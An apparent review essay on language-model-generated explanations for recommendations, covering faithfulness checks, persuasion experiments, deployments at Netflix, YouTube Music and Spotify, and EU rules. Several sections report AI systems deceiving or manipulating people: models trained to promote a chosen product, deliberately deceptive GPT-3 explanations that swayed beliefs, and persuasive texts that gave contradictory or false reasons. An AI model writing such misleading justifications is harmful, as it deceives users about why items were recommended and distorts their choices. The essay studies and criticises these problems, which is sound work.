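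Even when a prompt contains only measured influences on a recommendation, the language model can misinterpret them. In *DaLimeLlama*, Lubos, Polat Erdeniz and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 the output of LIME for recommendations from a cosmetics shop. They told the model to use only this output, but also to be persuasive. One text recommended a soap because many customers had bought it, citing 13 purchases, and then called it a "hidden gem". Another told a customer it was great that she didn't prioritise best-sellers, because the cream was a popular choice.

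Eight people rated these texts 4.0 out of 5 for helping them understand why the shop recommended a product, compared with 2.2 for LIME's raw output, a list of feature names and values. The study therefore mainly shows that people prefer sentences to technical lists. It doesn't show whether they noticed the contradictions. Two easy improvements to test would be removing the instruction to persuade and stating in words whether each feature raised or lowered the score.

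Language models do not always use extra material in a prompt. When Wardatzky and colleagues added up to 20 films from the user's history to prompts that already contained PGPR's path, the texts still cited only the path. Two of the researchers found this by reading ten texts for each of their 18 prompts. Texts from a larger and a smaller language model also cited only the path. The researchers suggest the prompts may have been too long and dense, and recommend keeping them short.

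The additional history therefore did not make these texts less faithful, but designers can't count on a language model to ignore such material. In the experiment by Oshchepkov and Tommasel, the model used the listener's tastes to make a popularity ranking look personal. PGPR's path already names a film the user has watched, so a model given that path may have had less need for other material to make the text personal. Giving the model only what the recommender used would prevent the problem in both cases, although users have given path-based texts low ratings.

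### Using the recommender's own weights

Leng and colleagues object to SHAP because it can misrepresent what a model calculates, and they cite evidence that it often gets the direction of a feature's influence wrong in deep learning models. FIRE's decision trees may be less affected. Leng and colleagues' recommender instead shows the weights it gives to similar users and restaurants when it makes a prediction, and breaks each weight down into contributions from attributes such as bike parking.

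A program selects the neighbours and attributes with the most weight, and GPT-4o may cite only these. Leng and colleagues report that this grounding reduced false claims about restaurants. Drafting and scoring several texts takes more computation than a single prompt, and a service has to replace its recommender to use the method.

An attribute's contribution explains why the recommender gave weight to a similar restaurant, but not why it predicted a high rating. For example, bike parking could make two restaurants similar, while the high prediction comes from the other restaurant's good ratings. A sentence that gives bike parking as the reason would leave out those ratings.

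This method has better user evidence than FIRE, although in the restaurant experiment its lead over the SHAP-based texts was significant for understanding but not for transparency. The researchers treat the result as a comparison of whole methods, not as a test of where the reasons came from. In a supplement, Leng and colleagues note that most earlier work on language-model explanations relied on case studies or small groups of raters rather than randomised experiments with users.

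### Counterfactual justifications

A counterfactual justification describes what the recommender would have suggested without part of the user's history. For example, a service could tell a user that without *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, it would have recommended *Mean Girls* instead of *John Wick*. A researcher can check this by deleting the two films from her history and running the recommender again. If *Mean Girls* takes first place, the justification is faithful, because it only describes what the recommender does after the deletion.

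Trying every combination of films would take too long, so methods such as ACCENT estimate each film's effect separately. Suppose *John Wick* leads *Mean Girls* by 0.9 points. ACCENT estimates that the lead would shrink by 0.6 points if the recommender had never learned from *Taken*, and by 0.4 without *The Equalizer*. It adds films to the justification, starting with the one with the largest effect, until their total effect exceeds the lead. Here two films are enough, because their total is 1.0. The estimates become less accurate as the number of films grows, so the service should still check the result. For ACCENT, this means retraining the recommender without those films, which takes a lot of computation to do for every justification.

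A true counterfactual can still leave out the main reason for a recommendation. In the example with *Ronin*, a service could truthfully tell the user that she would have been shown *Speed* without *Gladiator* in her history, even though *Titanic* contributed more to the score. Deleting *Gladiator* also doesn't test any theme that a language model adds to the explanation, such as a love of historical epics.

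*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (Hasami and Mansoury, 2025) cites an earlier user study in which people preferred detailed counterfactuals to general statements about how a system works. This is encouraging for counterfactuals, but it doesn't show that people can tell a checked one from an invented one.

### Filtering the history first

Hasami and Mansoury worried that ACCENT tends to cite popular films even to people with unusual tastes, so they had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, remove films that seemed out of character before ACCENT searched for a justification. The model writes a profile of the user from her whole history, then rewrites it with each film left out in turn. This procedure discards the film whose absence changes the profile most, and repeats until five films are gone.

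The recommender still uses the films that the filter discards. A counterfactual about the remaining films can therefore be true while leaving out a discarded film that had more influence. If the filter removed *Titanic* as out of character, the service could still cite *Gladiator* as the reason for recommending *Ronin*, but the user wouldn't learn that *Titanic* mattered more. If she had watched *Titanic* only to please a friend, it would be the film she most wanted to delete. Like Wang's preference-matching method, the filter can make a reason fit the user better while hiding a mistake by the recommender.

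Hasami (2025), in *LLM-augmented counterfactual explanations*, measured the filter's effect on faithfulness with a simple model that estimated the probability that an item would stay among the user's top recommendations. Removing the films cited in the justification lowered that probability by 1.9 percentage points without the filter and 1.2 points with it. For video games, the reductions were 10.0 and 9.6 points. The films cited in the filtered justifications thus had about a third less effect, though Hasami considers the results with and without the filter comparable.

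The numbers are small partly because ACCENT only tries to move an item out of first place, and an item can lose first place but stay near the top. Hasami used the simple model to avoid retraining the recommender for every justification, so the results don't establish how often the deletions would have changed the recommender's first recommendation.

The filter also left more users without a counterfactual. For films, the share of cases in which ACCENT found none rose from 14.6 to 21.2 per cent in the paper with Mansoury, and from 19.8 to 21.2 per cent in the thesis. For video games, the share barely changed in either.

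Justifications matched users' usual preference for popular or obscure items only somewhat better, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In the thesis, discarding the most influential films did better than the language model on three of four scores for film popularity. This method needs no language model, but it excludes the strongest reasons for the recommendation.

Filtering is also slow. The typical user in the film data had 76 films in their history, so removing five films takes about 370 profiles. At 10 to 15 seconds per profile, that is about 1 to 1.5 hours per user. Neither the paper nor the thesis tested whether people accept the filtered justifications.

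### Checking claims after writing

A service can also let the language model write freely, then split the text into single claims and compare each with the recommender's record. It could do this with a justification for *Ronin* such as "You enjoyed *Heat*, so try another tense crime thriller with Robert De Niro."

| Claim | What the records contain | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The user enjoyed *Heat* | She watched it, but there is no rating | Change "enjoyed" to "watched" |
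| *Ronin* is a crime thriller with De Niro | True of the film, but the recommender did not use it | Drop it, or present it only as a description |
| *Heat* is the reason for the recommendation | *Heat* contributed 7% of the score | Name *Titanic* and *Gladiator* instead |

The corrected text could read, "We recommend *Ronin* mainly because many people who watched *Titanic* and *Gladiator* also watched it." This sentence describes both the evidence and the method.

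The third claim is easy to lose because only the word "so" expresses it. A program that split the sentence into facts about *Heat* and *Ronin* would find nothing seriously wrong. The splitting step therefore has to keep every claim about why the service recommended the film. Kabongo and colleagues use one language model to extract statements from reviews and a smaller one to discard those that are not explanatory or contain more than one point. A service could adapt this method to justifications, but would need to define "explanatory" as giving the recommender's reasons instead of a customer's.

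Existing checks usually compare the text with facts about the item. *Factual and Informative Review Generation for Explainable Recommendation* (2022), which introduced PRAG, counts a text as factual if it agrees with any existing review of the product. Two opposite statements about a hotel's noise could both pass if reviewers disagreed. In *Beyond Persuasion* (2024), a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a recommender's statement matches information about the item. The De Niro sentence could score well on either check. *MATRAG* (2026) comes closer, with a score meant to measure whether the text agrees with both the retrieved evidence and the rationale of the recommendation.

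Checking takes time and money. For a text with three claims, a service might need one request to a language model to split the text, three to check the claims and one to rewrite it. If the checker misjudged 5 per cent of claims, each independently, it would make at least one mistake in about 14 per cent of such texts. Some checks need only an ordinary program, which can look up whether *Heat* was among the largest contributors. But the method only works if the recommender keeps a record of what influenced its choices.

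There is little evidence that people accept the corrected texts. Maes and colleagues cite an experiment by Furumai and colleagues in which splitting and fact-checking statements made them more factual and more persuasive, but the experiment was small and used simulated users. A text that says less about a film's attractions might well appeal less to real people.

### Evidence, corrections and labels

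A service could show the evidence beside the text, such as the watched films that contributed most to a recommendation. The user could then see when a sentence about *Heat* left out *Titanic*. This takes little extra work if the recommender already records contributions, but too much detail could overwhelm people. Maes and colleagues raise the same concern about letting users read the prompt. A visible prompt also shows only what the language model received. If it contained no information about how the recommender works, users could tell that the stated reason was not based on the recommender's workings, but they still wouldn't know the real reason.

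An editable profile lets the user correct wrong assumptions, such as a taste for horror films inferred from someone else's use of her account. This addresses justifications that accurately reflect bad data. If the recommender updates immediately, she can also remove *Titanic* and see whether *Ronin* disappears. Her edits have to change the profile the recommender uses, because editing a separate profile written for the language model would change only the justifications. Maes and colleagues suggest, as a subject for future research, giving users more control over a system's assumptions through ordinary language.

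Labelling a justification as machine-written is easier and needs no access to the recommender. Maes and colleagues report that such labels consistently reduced trust in user experiments. In two large experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels made people less likely to believe misleading AI-generated content, though by how much varied considerably with the label. These experiments did not test recommendation justifications, so the effect there could differ.

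Lower trust is useful when a justification is wrong, but labeling every justification as written by a language model could make people doubt the faithful ones too. The label also doesn't correct the stated reason. With a more specific notice, the service could tell users that it chose the film based on other viewers' ratings and that the text describes the film. Researchers could test whether this notice lowers trust only in justifications that give a different reason.

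## Effects on users' choices and legal duties

An unfaithful justification does more harm if it changes what people watch or buy. Maes and colleagues therefore call a justification misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. They count unfaithful justifications as inaccurate, so a persuasive justification can be misleading even if every statement about the item is true.

Elsewhere they use a narrower condition, that the text persuades someone to accept a flawed recommendation. Suppose a user reads that the service chose *The Bourne Identity* because she likes spies, then watches it and enjoys it. The recommendation was good, so under the narrower condition the text didn't mislead her. But she now falsely believes that the service tracks her taste for spies, and she may trust its next suggestion for that reason. The broader definition covers this false belief.

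Maes and colleagues also note that companies that own recommenders and sellers who supply the items have an incentive to persuade. A company could choose a style of explanation that makes its system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy than it is. For example, the explanation could cite a user's favourite genres when the system had mainly used her location.

### When a good description is enough

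Someone choosing a film may not care how the recommender found it. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov take this view in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), where their texts are meant to help people decide, not to explain why the system recommended an item. If the system recommends *Ronin* because it shares viewers with *Titanic*, knowing this gives the user little idea of what *Ronin* is like.

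Descriptions may also help people try new things. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) studied spoken or written introductions to songs and found that becoming absorbed in a story was the strongest predictor of pleasant discoveries outside listeners' usual tastes. Learning something about the artist had a weaker effect but was easier to bring about. An introduction can absorb listeners in a story and teach them about the artist without making any claim about the recommender.

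This defence works if the text only describes the item, and does so fairly. "*Ronin* is a tense crime thriller" makes no claim about the recommender, but "We chose *Ronin* because you like crime thrillers" does. A heading such as "Why we recommend this" would present even the first sentence as a reason for the recommendation.

The defence fails when the real reason would change how much weight the user gives the recommendation. Suppose an online marketplace lists a tent first because the manufacturer paid for the position, with the text "We picked this tent because you often camp in the rain." The tent may be waterproof, and the customer may often camp in the rain. But she will probably assume that the marketplace compared tents on her behalf, and she may stop looking. If she knew about the payment, which even an accurate description of the tent doesn't reveal, she would have a good reason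 to compare the tents herself.

A description can also hide a sensitive guess. A shop might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant and recommend a loose dress, with a description of its summer colours. She can't correct the guess or object to it if she doesn't know about it.

### How slanted texts changed film choices

Maes and colleagues suggest measuring persuasion by comparing how often people choose an item with and without the justification. Balog and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with 129 people in the United States. Participants first marked which of 400 films they had seen and how much they liked them. Three collaborative filters then jointly ranked the films each person had not seen, and the researchers split the ranking into thirds.

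In each of 12 tasks, a participant imagined being offered a free film on a journey and chose between three films, one from each third. Every film had a title, poster and synopsis. In ten tasks, each film also had a text built from four short comments that crowd workers had taken from reviews, such as "full of action" or "a bad remake". A neutral text had two positive and two negative comments. In eight tasks, one film chosen at random had a slanted text instead, with either three or four positive comments or three or four negative ones.

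The table shows how often participants chose a film when its own text was neutral, mostly positive or mostly negative.

| Film's place in the ranking | Neutral text | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle third | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Bottom third | 32% | 38% | 21% |

With a positive text, about six more people in every hundred chose the lowest-ranked film. Balog and colleagues describe this as an increase of almost 19 per cent, and the drop for the top film with a negative text as 9 per cent. These are relative changes, and the underlying differences are within the margins of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. The evidence is stronger when the two texts for the lowest-ranked film are compared directly: 38 per cent chose it with a positive text and 21 per cent with a negative one, and the margins around these figures do not overlap.

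The lowest-ranked film was the worst option only by the recommenders' ranking. Participants did not watch the films, and without any texts they chose the top-ranked film only 43 per cent of the time. Adding neutral texts to all three films raised the share choosing the lowest-ranked one from 26 to 32 per cent, as large a change as the positive slant produced.

Participants saw the comments either as a list with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons or as sentences written by PaLM, an older Google language model. The comments' slant had more effect in the lists. For the lowest-ranked film, the gap between positive and negative texts was 21 points with lists and 12 with sentences. For the middle film, positive and negative sentences did about equally well (39 and 40 per cent). Fluent writing may have made the balance of good and bad points harder to notice.

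All the comments came from real reviews, and none was presented as the recommender's reason. The experiment is therefore evidence that a writer can steer users' choices by selecting which opinions to include. A false reason might have a larger or smaller effect.

### Models trained to promote a product

Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems*, trained language models to write unusually persuasive justifications for a chosen product. They report that close to half of the simulated users, played by GPT-3.5, changed their choices. The only human participants were ten volunteers who rated the persuasiveness of some texts, which helped the researchers decide which language model should simulate the users.

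In the test behind this figure, GPT-3.5 received a real customer's purchase history and chose between the promoted product and the item the customer had bought next. It chose the promoted product 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Picking at random would give 50 per cent, and Chen and colleagues report no comparable figure for texts written by an unbiased model. The result therefore doesn't show that the texts changed even the simulated choices.

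A second test, which did include that comparison, had simulated shoppers rank ten products by how persuasive their justifications were. The shoppers ranked the promoted product much higher when a biased model had written them. This is better evidence that someone could train a model to favour a product, but it is no better as evidence of how many real people would buy it.

### Deceptive explanations of news and trivia

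Research with real participants has found that false explanations can be persuasive in other settings. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 people, who judged either news headlines or trivia. For each of 20 statements, they rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half saw only the verdict, and the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. Roughly half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

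Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, wrong verdicts lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who said they knew more about a topic were no less affected.

Maes and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that inaccurate explanations can persuade more than honest ones. For headlines, the deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more, but Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. Some of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The trivia results need particular care because the paper's own example labels a true statement, that a plane's black box is bright orange, as deceptive.

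Belief in false headlines rose less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict, so readers seem to have noticed some bad arguments. Noticing bad logic would not help much with recommendations, where an unfaithful reason can be logical. But people know their own tastes better than they know the facts behind most headlines, so they may be harder to persuade about a film.

### What companies have reported

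Netflix has published one of the most detailed accounts of a deployed system. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared short justifications with no justification for five weeks among tens of millions of members using the mobile app. With justifications, viewing of titles that members had not watched before rose by 0.2 per cent, and the number of sessions in which they found something to play rose by 0.3 per cent. If members without justifications found something to play in 600 of every 1,000 sessions, the 0.3 per cent increase would mean about two more such sessions.

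Each text links the recommended title to one the member has watched, for example by comparing a holiday romance to *My Secret Santa*. But Netflix generates the texts for each title, not for each member, and a separate model then picks the one that best fits the member. The language model therefore writes the reason without information about why the system would recommend the title to that member. The link may still match the real reason if the recommender happened to rely on the same film.

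Netflix also uses LLM judges to check the texts, but gives them only the text and information about the two titles. The judges can therefore detect a false comparison, but not an unfaithful one, which misstates why the title was recommended. Kong and colleagues report that no member complaints about quality were escalated during the test, but members couldn't have detected an unfaithful comparison either.

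YouTube Music reported a much larger effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, had Google's Gemini model sort each listener's history into groups of similar artists, suggest unfamiliar artists for each group, and write the explanations at the same time. Engagement on the app's music discovery sections rose by 22.43 per cent. The new system changed the suggested artists as well as the explanations, so the increase can't be credited to the explanations alone.

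A reason written together with the suggestion is more likely to be faithful than one added later. It still might not explain why the app showed the artist, because the app also draws suggestions from collaborative filtering. Liu and colleagues remove artists that don't exist or that the listener has already played, and use an LLM judge to rate how well the suggestions fit. They don't describe a test of whether the stated reasons influenced the suggestions.

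Spotify's best-known figure comes with little detail. Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024) reports that people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when Spotify gave context about why it was recommended. ZenML's *LLM-Powered Personalized Music Recommendations and AI DJ Commentary* more cautiously reports that people were up to four times more likely to click in some cases, especially for niche content. One of its sample texts calls a new single a "metalcore adrenaline rush". This describes the music but gives no reason for recommending it, so a good description may be enough to get people to click.

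A Spotify employee who voices the company's AI DJ told Michigan Public (2024) that listeners skip a song less often when they know why Spotify recommended it, but the company declined to share its research. Spotify makes a stronger claim in *Prompted Playlist in Beta Coming to Premium Listeners in More Markets*, an announcement about a newer feature that builds playlists from written requests. It says a line beside each song "tells you exactly why it landed in your playlist", but gives no evidence. A faithful line could restate part of the request, but the feature also uses the listener's whole history and current music trends, which would be hard to cover in one line.

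*CARTS* (2025) tested similar texts in online shopping, using language models to write titles for rows of products, such as one praising "sleek and high-performance" laptops. The titles raised the click-through rate by 0.8 per cent and the add-to-basket rate by 6.28 per cent compared with an earlier explanation model. Clicks, plays and purchases are useful measures of persuasion, but a misleading text could raise them as easily as a faithful one.

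### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main European rule on explaining recommenders. It requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing those parameters. The law firm Freshfields summarises this as a duty to explain why the platform suggests certain content and how much parameters such as watch history, location or user ratings matter. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily in the place where the ranked items appear. The largest platforms must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling.

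The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores material for its users and shares it with the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A service that streams only films it has licensed, or a shop that sells only its own stock, would probably fall outside Article 27.

Even a faithful justification for one item would not meet these requirements. The table uses the corrected text for *Ronin*: "We recommend *Ronin* mainly because many people who watched *Titanic* and *Gladiator* also watched it."

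| Requirement | Does the text meet it? |
|---|---|
| Put the information in the terms and conditions | No, it appears beside one film |
| Give the most significant criteria | Partly, since it mentions shared viewers but might omit criteria such as release date |
| Explain the criteria's relative importance | No, "mainly" applies only to this film |
| Describe the options for changing them | No, unless the service adds a link or instructions |

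The terms and conditions have the opposite limitation, because they can't show a user which films led to the recommendation of *Ronin*. Maes and colleagues warn that an explanation of one recommendation can give a false impression of the whole system, and suggest stating how far the explanation generalises.

Article 27 does not require a reason beside each item, so an unfaithful reason does not automatically breach it. But if a platform's terms state that it ranks songs by popularity, while the text beside a song cites the listener's love of metal, a regulator could reasonably ask which is true.

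Article 26 sets a stricter rule for paid promotion. A platform must label each advertisement, identify who paid for it, and give the main parameters used to decide who sees it. The marketplace would therefore have to label the tent as an advertisement, however well the text described it. This duty depends on payment for the promotion, so Article 26 might not apply if the marketplace favoured the tent only because it earned a higher commission on each sale. The marketplace would still have to disclose the commission under Article 27 if it was a main parameter.

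### Enforcement of the Digital Services Act

The European Commission issued its first decision that a company had broken the DSA on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). The violations included the deceptive design of X's blue checkmarks and problems with its advertising archive (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). They did not include a breach of Article 27.

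The Commission's finding about X's checkmarks may be relevant to justifications. It rests on Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which bans interfaces that deceive users or distort their choices, except where EU consumer or data protection law already covers the practice. Users could take a checkmark as proof that X had verified an account, much as they could take "picked for you" as proof that a service had considered their tastes. No case has tested whether the Commission would apply Article 25 to a justification shown beside a film.

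Most of the cases about recommenders concern the risks they create for society. On 26 January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover how the company manages such risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission extended investigation into X regarding recommender systems risk management*. In February, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, breached the DSA. TikTok rejected the finding, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Later decisions against the marketplaces Temu and AliExpress concerned illegal products.

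On 5 May 2026, Ireland's media regulator opened two investigations of Facebook that relate more closely to Article 27. They cover whether users can select and change their preferred recommender. That question concerns control over the ranking, not whether the reasons given for individual items are true.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for text written by language models, mostly about its origin. Under Article 50, companies must tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and providers of systems that generate text must mark the output so that software can detect it. Neither duty requires the reasons a service gives for its recommendations to be true. The Act set August 2026 as the general starting date for both duties.

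Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision about them. It applies to decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it would not cover a film or song recommendation.

Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. Like the definition by Maes and colleagues, it combines deception with an effect on choices. But the ban applies only if the distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A misleading text that steers people into a ruinous investment might meet that condition, but one that persuades them to watch a film they won't enjoy would fall far short of it.
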